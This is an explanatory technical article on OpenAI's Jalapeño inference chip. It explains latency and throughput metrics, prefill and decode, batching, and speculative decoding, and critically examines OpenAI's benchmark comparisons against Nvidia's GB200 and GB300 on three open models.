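# Jalapeño's latency gains for interactive ChatGPT and agent workloads

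## What Jalapeño is and how the speed of an AI service is measured

Jalapeño is a computer chip for running large language models, the AI systems behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is OpenAI's first chip of its own, and the company designed it with the chip company Broadcom. It does only inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training, the process that produces a model, needs other hardware, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia, among others, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI uses the chip itself and does not sell it, which TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls "captive silicon".

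The two companies announced Jalapeño on 24 June 2026 and gave almost no numbers. OpenAI (2026) reported that engineering samples were running models in its laboratory, and promised "substantially better" performance per watt than the best existing chips. OpenAI also wanted one chip to come close to both the most text processed per second for all users together and the fastest answers for a single user, although the chips that are best at one are generally not the best at the other.

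The numbers came out on 25 August in a talk at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, and in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). On three publicly available models, Jalapeño completed requests with 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency than Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, and it performed 2.1 to 4.1 times better on what OpenAI calls highly interactive workloads. At the time, OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of the year.

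The project's original goal may have been cost rather than speed. When Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, asked Richard Ho, who runs hardware at OpenAI, about the original mission, Ho answered with the cost of inference. Accounts of how long the work took differ mostly because they count from different starting points. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team.

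The Hot Chips talk, which ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers slide by slide, included this specification:

| Property | Value | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Package power rating | 700 W | How many chips a given power supply can run |
| Memory | 216 GiB of HBM4 | How much of a model, and of users' conversations, one chip can hold |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | How fast the chip can read what it holds |
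| Arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops at 4-bit precision | How fast the chip can calculate |

HBM4 is the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The 13.4 petaflops in the last row means 13.4 million billion operations a second on four-bit numbers. Four-bit numbers are imprecise but adequate for running a finished model. Tom's Hardware, in *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), doubts they are precise enough for training, and lists a much lower speed of 3.4 petaflops for eight-bit numbers.

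The 13.4-petaflop figure is for the B0, a revised version of the chip that was still in the factory in August. All the published tests ran on the earlier A0, according to Shan and colleagues. The chip is rated at 700 watts, but its sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts on the workloads OpenAI tested.

### From the prompt to the last token

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Suppose someone pastes in an 8,000-token document and asks for a summary, and the model produces one of 1,000 tokens.

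The system first processes the prompt in a phase called prefill, which runs all 8,000 tokens through the model in parallel. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it needs when processing later tokens. The system keeps these in memory in the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the summary.

The next stage is decode, which takes 999 rounds. In each round, the system runs the newest token through the whole model, compares it with the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and produces one more token. It also adds the input token's keys and values to the cache, so it doesn't have to recompute the whole text so far on every round. In ordinary decoding, each round must wait for the previous one to finish, because each token depends on the one before.

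It gets big, though. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes, for one user and 16-bit numbers, as

2 × *L* × *h* × *d* × *n* × 2

where *L* is the number of layers, *h* the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer), *d* the length of each key or value, and *n* the number of tokens so far. The first 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values, the last because each number takes two bytes. Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 80 layers, eight such heads and keys of length 128. That makes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so 2.6 gigabytes for the 8,000-token document and 42.9 gigabytes for a context of 131,000 tokens. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model itself, take 140 gigabytes. One user with a very long document can therefore occupy almost a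 third as much memory as the model does.

### Why prefill waits for arithmetic and decode for memory

Both phases use the same weights on the same chip, but they run into different limits because the chip does a different amount of computation for each byte it fetches from memory.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations performed per byte read. Each chip has a threshold intensity, equal to its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. For Jalapeño, that is 13.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second divided by 15.4 × 10¹² bytes per second, or about 870 operations per byte. The arithmetic units are the bottleneck for work above this threshold, and memory bandwidth is the bottleneck for work below it.

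A four-bit weight takes up half a byte. For each token, the chip performs about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to about four operations per byte. In prefill, the chip fetches the weight once and uses it for many tokens, so even a slice of 1,000 prompt tokens gives about 4,000 operations per byte, far above the break-even of 870. In decode for a single user, the chip has to fetch the weight again for every token, because the full set of weights is much too large to keep beside the arithmetic units. It therefore performs only about four operations per byte, less than half a percent of the break-even, and practically all of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

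Serving more people at once raises the number of operations per byte, but often not enough to reach the chip's break-even point. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzes decode for 64 requests processed together on Nvidia's H20, which has a break-even of only 74 operations per byte. The intensity was about 11, so even with the memory running at 80% of its peak bandwidth, the arithmetic units could reach only 12% of their peak speed.

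For ordinary traffic, more petaflops shorten the wait before an answer starts, and more terabytes per second shorten the wait for each token after that. This rule has exceptions at the extremes. Prefill reuses the weights very little when the prompt is very short, such as 64 tokens, so it is increasingly limited by memory bandwidth. Decode is increasingly limited by arithmetic when there are many simultaneous requests. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate prefill and decode chips, found in its modelling that the decode chips were slower than Nvidia's H100 at 256 simultaneous requests for this reason.

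### Measuring one user's wait

Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. It includes prefill, network delay and any time the request spends in a queue. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) warns that the queue may be the largest part under heavy load. Time between tokens is the average gap between successive tokens after the first. Its inverse, interactivity, is the number of output tokens per second that one user receives. A gap of 50 milliseconds gives an interactivity of 20 tokens per second, or roughly 900 English words a minute.

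End-to-end latency, or time to last token, runs from sending the request to receiving the end of the answer. It follows from the other two:

end-to-end latency = time to first token + (output tokens − 1) × time between tokens

The "minus one" is there because the first token has already arrived. If the first token takes 0.5 seconds, the gap between tokens is 20 milliseconds and the answer has 501 tokens, the user waits 0.5 + 500 × 0.02 = 10.5 seconds. Halving the gap cuts the wait to 5.5 seconds, while halving the time to first token saves only 0.25 seconds. An answer of 11 tokens takes 0.7 seconds, and halving the time to first token still saves 0.25 seconds, while halving the gap saves only 0.1 seconds.

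The same term sometimes refers to different quantities. Gaikwad uses "time between tokens" for the gaps between tokens as they reach the user, including network delays, and "inter-token latency" for the gaps at the server. NVIDIA's *Metrics* uses "inter-token latency" for the average gap and treats it as the same thing as "time per output token". "Tokens per second per user" is more ambiguous. It can mean either the inverse of the gap or the whole output divided by the end-to-end latency, and a slow start lowers only the second figure. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the guide to the public benchmark that OpenAI used, gives the two measures different names. They are 50 and 48 tokens per second for the 501-token answer, but 50 and 16 for the 11-token answer.

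### Batching and the Pareto frontier

An operator also cares about throughput, the total number of tokens per second that a system processes for all users. Decode for one user leaves the arithmetic units almost idle, so an operator can run many users' requests through the model in the same pass, which is called batching. The number of requests that a system is serving at one moment is its concurrency. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch, but it has to read a separate KV cache for each request because each user has a different conversation. Each additional request therefore adds memory traffic and makes everyone in the batch wait a little longer for the pass to finish.

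Take an invented machine that draws 10 kilowatts. Fetching the weights takes 10 milliseconds per pass, and each user's cache adds 0.1 milliseconds.

| | 10 users | 200 users |
|---|---|---|
| Time between tokens | 11 ms | 30 ms |
| Interactivity | 91 tokens/s per user | 33 tokens/s per user |
| Throughput | 909 tokens/s | 6,667 tokens/s |
| Energy per output token | 11 joules | 1.5 joules |

With 200 users, each waits almost three times as long for a token, and the machine produces more than seven times as many tokens from the same electricity. The tradeoff can be steeper in real systems. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the throughput of each graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip Nvidia sells) from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

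Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, derived the general shape of this trade-off in a blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Latency has a floor because even a lone user has to wait while the chips read the weights. Cost also has a floor, because adding users saves nothing more once the batch is big enough for arithmetic to become the limit. Pope said the economics can be a thousand times worse without batching. He put the point where the savings stop at around 300 simultaneous requests on most GPUs, and higher for models that use only a fraction of their weights on any one token. The same calculation for Jalapeño, 870 divided by 4, gives a little under 220.

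Pope also compared the passes to trains that leave on a timetable, typically every 20 milliseconds, whether or not they are full. A request that just misses one waits 20 milliseconds for the next, which takes another 20 milliseconds to run, so the longest total is 40 milliseconds. A chip needs roughly 20 milliseconds to read its entire memory once. Jalapeño would take about 15 milliseconds to read its 216 GiB at 15.4 TB/s. An operator who wants a shorter interval than that has to spread the model over more chips, so that each chip reads less per pass.

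An operator can run the same machine with different batch sizes and different ways of dividing the model among chips. Each setting gives a point on a chart with interactivity on one axis and throughput on the other. A setting of the invented machine that gave each user 30 tokens per second and 5,000 in total would be a bad choice, because the 200-user setting beats it on both measures. The Pareto frontier consists of the points where neither speed per user nor throughput can rise without the other falling. The 10-user and 200-user settings both lie on it if no other setting beats them on both measures, and the choice between them depends on how much the users need fast responses.

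Comparing two chips therefore means comparing two curves, and the ratio of their throughputs depends on the interactivity at which they are compared. Near the slower chip's maximum interactivity, its throughput falls almost to zero. A faster chip can still serve a large batch at that interactivity, so its throughput may be many times higher even if its maximum interactivity is only modestly higher.

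OpenAI's throughput figures are "mixed", meaning they count input and output tokens together. In a test with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, eight of every nine tokens counted are input tokens, which prefill processes in bulk.

### Why OpenAI chose the last token and the joule

At Hot Chips, OpenAI based its case on time to last token, as a measure of the user's experience, and tokens per joule, as a measure of efficiency. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI preferred these to time to first token and throughput per chip.

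The main reason to measure the time to the last token is the use of agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. A person can start reading a streamed answer as soon as it begins, but an agent usually cannot act on an incomplete instruction. Its next step has to wait for the full output, and OpenAI stresses that such delays compound over a whole task. The measure also includes both prefill and decode, so a chip cannot score well by being quick at prefill and slow at decode. However, it does not distinguish five seconds of silence followed by a burst of text from five seconds of steady output, though a person at a screen would notice the difference.

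Tokens per joule is the same measure as throughput per unit of power. A watt is one joule per second, so tokens per second per kilowatt equals tokens per kilojoule. The measure matters to OpenAI because electricity for its data centres, rather than money or floor space, currently limits the company, according to Shan and colleagues. If a site gets at most 100 megawatts, the number of people it can serve depends on how many tokens it produces per joule, however many chips that takes.

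Measuring throughput per kilowatt favors Jalapeño, which has a lower power rating than its rivals. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. On DeepSeek R1, one of the three test models, Jalapeño's peak throughput was about 1.7 times the GB300's per kilowatt but about a sixth lower per chip. The per-kilowatt figure is the right one for a company short of power, while a company short of chips would look at the per-chip figure.

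Chip ratings also leave out the host computers, switches and everything else in the rack. Shan and colleagues estimate that a complete 128-chip Jalapeño system needs roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. Their main comparison divides by all the power a site draws from the utility, and Jalapeño leads on that measure too.

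## GPT-OSS 120B: what OpenAI's latency figures measure

The figure of 1.7 to 3.6 times lower latency comes from one kind of test on three models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B is the smallest, with about 120 billion weights. DeepSeek R1 has 670 billion, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token.

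According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI ran GPT-OSS to test the limits of latency. With a small model, the chips read little data for each token, so the fixed delays of starting and coordinating work take up a larger share of the time. GPT-OSS is also a rough stand-in for a smaller ChatGPT model. Chen, Patel and Nishball picked it for the benchmark introduced in *InferenceMAX™* (2025), now called InferenceX, because they thought its size and memory use came closest to those of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

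### How the test works and who checked it

OpenAI used InferenceX's 8k/1k test, which SemiAnalysis' *Input and output sequence length* defines as roughly 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. A client program sends requests as fast as it can, up to a fixed number in progress at once, and records how long each takes. According to Chen and colleagues, the prompts are random sequences of tokens, so the system can't save work by reusing the cached beginning of an earlier prompt. Each prompt is 80% to 100% of the nominal length. Repeating the run at different settings gives the points for the Pareto frontier.

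The cap keeps the load steady, so the results include little of the queueing that can make up most of a user's wait on a busy service. Each request also has no earlier conversation behind it. Chen and colleagues meant 8k/1k to represent summarization. They used 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out for chat, and 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning models. OpenAI's August results don't cover the chat or reasoning tests, or the multi-turn agent test that SemiAnalysis prefers.

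Jalapeño and the Nvidia systems both used single-token prediction in the three main comparisons, according to the labels in OpenAI's appendix. In its account of the talk, ServeTheHome wrote that the Nvidia baselines used multi-token prediction, but that description matches only a separate DeepSeek comparison.

Ordinary InferenceX results come with a public script, logs and raw data, so anyone with the same hardware can rerun the tests. Outsiders can't do this for Jalapeño because they can't buy the chip. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and Shan and colleagues verified InferenceX runs in person at OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full suite. This check makes an invented or badly mistaken figure unlikely. It does less to rule out favorable selection, since OpenAI chose which results to publish.

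Shan and colleagues also checked the chip's accuracy. A system can gain speed by calculating less precisely, and a speed test on random prompts would not reveal the lost accuracy. All three models scored about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. That rules out gross errors, but the problems are short and easy for current models, so they are a weak check on whether accuracy holds up over an 8,000-token document.

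Shan and colleagues say the revised B0 delivers roughly 25% more performance per watt than the A0 used in these tests, so the production chip may perform better.

### Where 1.7 to 3.6 comes from

| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's latency | Nvidia's latency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.03 s | 1.80 s | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.65 s | 5.99 s | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.56 s | 5.31 s | 3.4 |

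These are end-to-end latencies. The two ends of the range involve different Nvidia chips as well as different models. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* pointed out that OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS. It's therefore unclear how much of the smaller gain on GPT-OSS is due to the model.

The GB200 result was also fairly old. OpenAI compared its chip with the best InferenceX results as of July 2026, but all 34 configurations tested on the GB200 date from 7 January 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on GB200 NVL72*. This kind of software improves quickly. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found that the GB200's maximum throughput on DeepSeek R1 had risen by 20% in little over a month. Jalapeño's software was improving even faster, and Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some speeds in less than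 two weeks. The 1.7 figure therefore compares a new chip that was still being rapidly tuned with a GPU that might have done better on newer software.

### Splitting the GPT-OSS time into prefill and decode

On GPT-OSS, the shortest time between tokens was 0.69 milliseconds on Jalapeño and 1.87 on the GB200. One user would receive 1,459 tokens per second from Jalapeño and 535 from the GB200, a 2.7-fold difference that is within the range of 2.1 to 4.1 that OpenAI gives for highly interactive workloads. The gain for the complete answer is smaller, at 1.7 times. In the laboratory, Shan and colleagues saw about 1,400 tokens per second on Jalapeño.

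Time to first token could explain the difference. OpenAI left it out of its summary figures. Subtracting the decode time from the total request time gives an estimate for Jalapeño but not for the GB200. An output of 1,024 tokens has 1,023 gaps between tokens. On Jalapeño, these gaps take 0.70 seconds in total, which leaves 0.33 seconds before the first token. On the GB200, they take 1.91 seconds, which is longer than the 1.80 seconds reported for the entire request.

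The GB200's two figures can't be the shortest gap between tokens and the shortest total time for 1,024-token outputs, even if they come from different runs. A run that delivered 1,024 tokens in 1.80 seconds would have had an average gap of at most 1.76 milliseconds, so 1.87 milliseconds wouldn't be the shortest. If both figures are averages of the usual kind, the outputs must have averaged no more than about 964 tokens.

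The GB300 figures have the same problem. At the shortest reported gaps between tokens, 1,023 gaps would take 6.04 seconds on DeepSeek R1 and 5.61 on Kimi K2.5, again longer than the reported totals. A mismatch on all three models suggests a common cause. The most likely one is that InferenceX varies output lengths the same way it varies input lengths. Chen and colleagues mention the 80% to 100% range for inputs. If it also applied to outputs, they would average 922 tokens, and the published gaps and totals would be consistent on every system.

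The split for GPT-OSS depends on the length assumed:

| Average output | Jalapeño: decode | Jalapeño: remainder | GB200: decode | GB200: remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0.70 s | 0.33 s | 1.91 s | impossible |
| 922 tokens | 0.63 s | 0.40 s | 1.72 s | 0.08 s |
| 819 tokens (80% of nominal) | 0.56 s | 0.47 s | 1.53 s | 0.27 s |

The remainders are upper limits on the time to first token, because the run with the shortest total may have had a slightly longer gap between tokens than the record. If so, more of its time went to decode and less to prefill.

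If each system's two figures come from the same run and the average output was longer than about 650 tokens, Jalapeño was slower than the GB200 to start answering but made up the delay during decode. With 922-token outputs, Jalapeño would be about 0.3 seconds behind at the first token and would catch up after roughly 270 tokens. The GB200 would therefore finish first on a very short answer to a long prompt.

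Jalapeño computes fast enough to start responding much sooner. Even if GPT-OSS used all 120 billion weights for every prompt token, at two operations each, a single chip running at the B0's peak rate would get through an average prompt in about 0.13 seconds, and the model uses only a fraction of its weights per token. So either the prefill software was still immature in August, or Jalapeño's two figures come from different runs. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the time to first token.

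The 1.7 ratio is specific to this mix of input and output. A longer answer to the same prompt would bring it closer to 2.7, because the start would make up less of the total time. It is also a ratio between best cases. At the GB200's shortest gap, 922 tokens take 1.72 seconds, so a run that finished in 1.80 seconds must have been close to the system's top speed, probably with one user on it. Either machine would take longer if it were full of users, and these figures don't show how the ratio would change.

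### How Jalapeño gets 53.7 times the throughput

OpenAI's most dramatic number for GPT-OSS is "≈53.7×" more throughput per kilowatt "at previous TBT", the shortest time between tokens that the GB200 had reached. At that speed, 535 tokens per second for each user, Jalapeño processes 22,935 input and output tokens per second per kilowatt, and the GB200 processes 427.

Shan and colleagues identify this GB200 point as the one with a concurrency of 1. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the hardware serving that one user. With lengths averaging 90% of nominal, a request contains about 8,300 tokens, so one request every 1.80 seconds is about 4,600 tokens per second. At 427 tokens per second per kilowatt, the system must have had a combined rating of about 10.8 kilowatts, or nine GB200 packages. Some of SemiAnalysis' GB200 runs used separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and with only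 one user, one group sits idle while the other works.

Jalapeño could serve almost five users per kilowatt at 535 output tokens per second each, a speed for which the GB200 needed almost 11 kilowatts per user. About one in nine of the tokens counted is an output token, so Jalapeño's 22,935 tokens per second per kilowatt include about 2,550 output tokens.

Few operators would run a GPU this way if their users could accept a slightly lower speed. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* shows how quickly the GB200 recovers:

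| Speed per user | Requests in progress on the GB200 system |
|---|---|
| 330 tokens/s | about 17 |
| 243 tokens/s | about 56 |
| 155 tokens/s | about 343 |

The same page gives a cost of $0.058 per million tokens at 330 tokens per second, and $1.86 per chip per hour. Dividing the hourly cost by the token cost gives about 32 million tokens per chip per hour, or roughly 7,400 tokens per second per kilowatt of rated power. So a 38% cut in speed raises the GB200's throughput about 17-fold. This is a rough estimate, because SemiAnalysis warns that its cost figures count chips differently when prefill and decode run on separate chips.

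OpenAI's summary figures don't include Jalapeño's throughput at 330 tokens per second, but it must lie between its throughput at 535 tokens per second, which is 22,935, and its peak of 85,448. Its throughput at 330 tokens per second is therefore between 3 and 12 times the GB200's. At peak throughput, when users get slower service, it is 1.9 times the GB200's. The two can't be compared above 535 tokens per second, because the GB200 had no result that fast.

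The 53.7 figure is therefore correct, but it depends heavily on where the GB200's curve ends, and better software could move that end. SemiAnalysis tested a different model, GLM-5, with TileRT, a program that avoids much of the delay between steps on a GPU. On eight Nvidia B200s, it reached 340 tokens per second for a single user, compared with a previous record of 181 for any GPU in SemiAnalysis's data. A similar gain on GPT-OSS would leave Jalapeño ahead on speed, but it would move the "previous TBT" comparison to a different point and change the figure.

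### What happens when the power figure changes

OpenAI adjusts throughput for power but doesn't adjust latency. An operator can often shorten the time between tokens by spreading a model over more chips, so two latency figures may come from very different amounts of hardware. OpenAI's summary figures don't include the number of chips used for each result.

For throughput, multiplying each peak by the package power rating, which is 1,200 watts for the GB200, undoes the adjustment and gives the work that one package does:

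| Model | Jalapeño, tokens/s per package | Nvidia, tokens/s per package | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,800 | 54,000 (GB200) | Jalapeño, by 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,700 | 16,500 (GB300) | GB300, by 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 (GB300) | GB300, by 30% |

The Nvidia package has higher throughput than Jalapeño on the two larger models. TechRadar puts the GB300's lead at 20% to 25% and calls it the more powerful chip "in all tests", but the GPT-OSS test used the GB200 instead, and Jalapeño beat it even without an adjustment for Jalapeño's lower rating. The GB200 figure looks sound, since the peak OpenAI used is close to the 52,037 tokens per second per chip that SemiAnalysis lists for GPT-OSS at 78 tokens per second per user.

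At matched speed, the adjustment changes the size of the lead but not the winner. Per package, the 53.7 becomes about 31.

Package ratings leave out a larger share of Jalapeño's power than of the GB300's. Shan and colleagues' estimate of 160 kilowatts for 128 chips covers two racks. The rack of Jalapeño chips draws 130 kilowatts, and the rack of host computers draws about 31 in production. That is 1,250 watts per chip, or 1.8 times the package rating. For the GB300, dividing SemiAnalysis's figure for throughput per chip by its figure for throughput per megawatt gives 2,120 watts per chip, or 1.5 times the rating.

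On that basis, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt falls from 1.7 times to about 1.4 times on DeepSeek R1, and from 1.5 times to about 1.3 times on Kimi K2.5. These ratios may still slightly overstate its lead, because Jalapeño's 160 kilowatts covers only the racks, while the GB300's figure covers the whole site. On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño remains about 6% ahead even when the comparison counts the power for its entire two racks but only the package power for the GB200.

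Using measured power could instead increase Jalapeño's lead. Dividing by its highest sustained draw, 550 watts, rather than its rated power would raise its peak lead on GPT-OSS from 1.9 to 2.4, but only if the GB200 had drawn its full 1,200 watts. OpenAI gave no measured figure for the GB200. SemiAnalysis records chip power during its public runs but keeps the raw files for only 90 days, so those from the January GB200 runs had expired months before OpenAI published its comparison.

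## DeepSeek R1: the largest gain, and how speculative decoding changes it

Jalapeño's largest lead came on DeepSeek R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that with both systems producing one token per pass, the shortest time between tokens was 1.43 milliseconds on Jalapeño and 5.90 on the GB300. At those speeds, a single user would receive 700 tokens per second on Jalapeño, 4.1 times as many as the 169 on the GB300. Shan and colleagues saw over 700 tokens per second in the laboratory with one request in progress.

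Jalapeño returned the complete answer 3.6 times faster than the GB300, so most of the gain per token carried over to the whole request. On GPT-OSS, a 2.7-fold gain per token shrank to 1.7-fold for the whole request. If outputs again averaged 922 tokens, decode took about 1.32 of Jalapeño's 1.65 seconds and 5.43 of the GB300's 5.99. That leaves at most 0.33 seconds before the first token on Jalapeño and 0.56 on the GB300, so Jalapeño probably produced its first token sooner here too.

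R1 left a shorter remainder on Jalapeño than GPT-OSS did (0.33 seconds against 0.40), which is odd because R1 is more than five times as large. OpenAI may have spread R1 over more chips. Shan and colleagues watched the team go from 8-chip to 32-chip configurations on a large model within eight days. Alternatively, the two GPT-OSS records may have come from different runs, in which case part of its apparent slow start isn't real.

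OpenAI's most extreme ratio also comes from R1. At 169 tokens per second per user, Jalapeño processes 12,258 input and output tokens per second per kilowatt, 104.3 times the GB300's 118. Like the 53.7 ratio on GPT-OSS, this one comes from the very end of the GPU's curve. If the GB300 was serving one user at that point, the published figures imply that it was using about eight packages to do so.

Jalapeño could give every user the GB300's best single-user speed and still produce slightly more tokens per kilowatt of rated power than the GB300 does at any speed. Jalapeño's figure is 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, compared with the GB300's peak of 11,781.

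However, OpenAI's main comparison leaves out speculative decoding, a standard method for getting more tokens per second out of a GPU. Few operators who cared about speed would run a GB300 without it.

### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one run of the large model. It works because a model can check text much faster than it can write it. When the tokens already exist, the model can process them in parallel, as it does in prefill.

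A small, fast model called the draft supplies the tokens to check. In the version on OpenAI's slide, which ServeTheHome describes, the draft makes seven guesses per round:

1. The draft writes seven tokens, one after another.
2. The large model runs the newest confirmed token and the seven guesses through its layers in a single pass. This gives its own prediction for what should follow each of the eight.
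3. The system goes through the guesses from left to right and keeps each one that agrees with the large model.
4. At the first guess that fails, the system puts in a token from the large model and throws away the remaining guesses, because they continue a text that no longer exists. If all seven pass, the large model's last prediction supplies an eighth token.

A round therefore yields at least one token and at most eight.

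If the system always picks the most likely token, it accepts a guess when that guess is the large model's top choice. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the check has to be random too. If the draft gave its guess a probability of *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the system keeps the guess with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least as large as *q*. After a rejection, it draws the replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft did, in proportion to the difference.

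Suppose only two tokens are possible. The draft model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the large model gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The draft model proposes A half the time, and the system keeps it in 80% of those cases, so A comes out 40% of the time. The draft model proposes B the other half of the time, and the system always keeps it. The system also replaces each rejected A with B, which adds 10% and brings B to 60%. These are exactly the large model's probabilities, so a bad draft slows the system down but doesn't make the answers worse.

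In multi-token prediction, a small add-on to the large model drafts the tokens, instead of a separate draft model. R1 comes with one such add-on layer, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries*. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI chose R1 for its tests partly because it is a good case for draft models.

The gain depends on how often the guesses pass. Let *a* be the probability that a guess passes, assumed to be the same for every guess, and *k* the number of guesses. A round always yields one token. It yields a second if the first guess passes (probability *a*), a third if the first two pass (*a*²), and so on. The expected number of tokens per round is

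1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵏ = (1 − *a*ᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − *a*)

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and seven guesses, each round produces an average of (1 − 0.168) / 0.2, or about 4.2 tokens. Only 21% of rounds produce all eight.

| Acceptance rate | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 7 guesses | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

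Long drafts help little unless the acceptance rate is high. At an acceptance rate of 0.6, guessing seven tokens instead of three yields only 0.3 more tokens per round.

The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens per round, because a round takes longer than an ordinary pass. If each draft turn takes 3% as long as a pass of the large model, seven turns add 21%, and 4.2 tokens per round make decode about 3.4 times faster. Checking can also take longer than an ordinary pass, because in a mixture-of-experts model such as R1, eight tokens may use many more experts than one, and the chips have to read the weights of all of them.

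### Why the benefit falls at high concurrency

Speculative decoding does extra arithmetic to reduce memory traffic. This works well for a single user, whose decoding leaves the arithmetic units almost idle, but a large batch already keeps those units busy.

With seven guesses and an acceptance rate of 0.8, the large model processes eight positions for every 4.2 tokens it keeps, or 1.9 times as much arithmetic per token as ordinary decode. The extra arithmetic has no noticeable effect while the chip has capacity to spare, but once that runs out, throughput falls by almost half. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, Jalapeño's break-even is a little under 220 tokens per pass, which 27 users reach at eight positions each. A mixture-of-experts model can process more tokens before reaching break-even, because the same batch is spread over many experts. An operator can also shorten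 the drafts as the load rises, since a single guess at the same acceptance rate needs only 1.1 times the arithmetic per token.

Measurements on the GB300 show how much the load matters. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Speculative decoding* compares it with and without multi-token prediction, using about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out:

| Speed per user | Single-token: tokens/s per chip | Multi-token: tokens/s per chip | Ratio | Requests in progress, single- and multi-token |
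|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 tokens/s | 6,821 | 13,357 | 2.0 | about 3,022 and 2,484 |
| 98 tokens/s | 560 | 8,316 | 15 | about 113 and 1,651 |
| 138 tokens/s | 180 | 3,821 | 21 | about 8 and 702 |

At 138 tokens per second, the single-token system is close to its speed limit and can serve only about eight requests. Speculation raises that limit, so the system can serve a large batch at the same speed. The 15x and 21x gains come from the larger batch and don't mean that the GPU runs 15 or 21 times faster. OpenAI's 104.3x gain comes from the same effect, except that a different chip raises the limit instead of a different decoding method.

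Multi-token prediction doubles throughput at 59 tokens per second even with thousands of requests in progress, so the GB300 evidently had unused compute capacity. One reason may be the time spent reading each user's KV cache. A single read can serve all the guessed tokens for that user.

### Jalapeño against a GB300 with multi-token prediction

OpenAI ran this comparison too. At Hot Chips it showed single-token Jalapeño against a GB300 using multi-token prediction on R1:

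| | GB300, single-token | GB300, multi-token |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's end-to-end latency | 3.6 times lower | 2.2 times lower |
| Jalapeño's peak throughput per kilowatt | 1.7 times higher | 1.5 times higher |

The figures in the last column are from ServeTheHome's account of the slides. If Jalapeño's latency was again 1.65 seconds, the GB300's was about 3.6 seconds, down from 5.99. The GB300's peak throughput rose by only about 11%. A system handling that many requests has little idle compute for speculative decoding to use, and most of the tokens counted are input tokens, which speculative decoding doesn't speed up.

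Per package, the GB300's lead in peak throughput grows from a fifth to about a third.

ServeTheHome's account contradicts the single-token labels on OpenAI's main charts, but OpenAI's separate multi-token comparison supports them. If the GB300 had already been using multi-token prediction in the main R1 chart, OpenAI would have had no reason to run the comparison again, and Jalapeño's lead wouldn't have dropped from 3.6 to 2.2. Shan and colleagues add to the confusion because their headline chart compares single-token Jalapeño with rivals using multi-token prediction. That SemiAnalysis chart measures throughput per megawatt of a site's total power.

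The multi-token comparison is closer to how people run GPUs. TechRadar notes that production systems on Nvidia hardware commonly use multi-token prediction. All the best-performing rival configurations that Shan and colleagues picked for their chart used it too. Nvidia's engineers also relied on it in 2025 when they tuned R1 for the lowest possible latency. Nvidia reports that they used R1's draft layer, extended to three layers, along with other optimizations to raise the single-user speed of eight B200s from 67 to 368 tokens per second. That is more than twice the 169 in OpenAI's GB300 chart, and on an older chip, though the prompts were only 1,000 tokens long.

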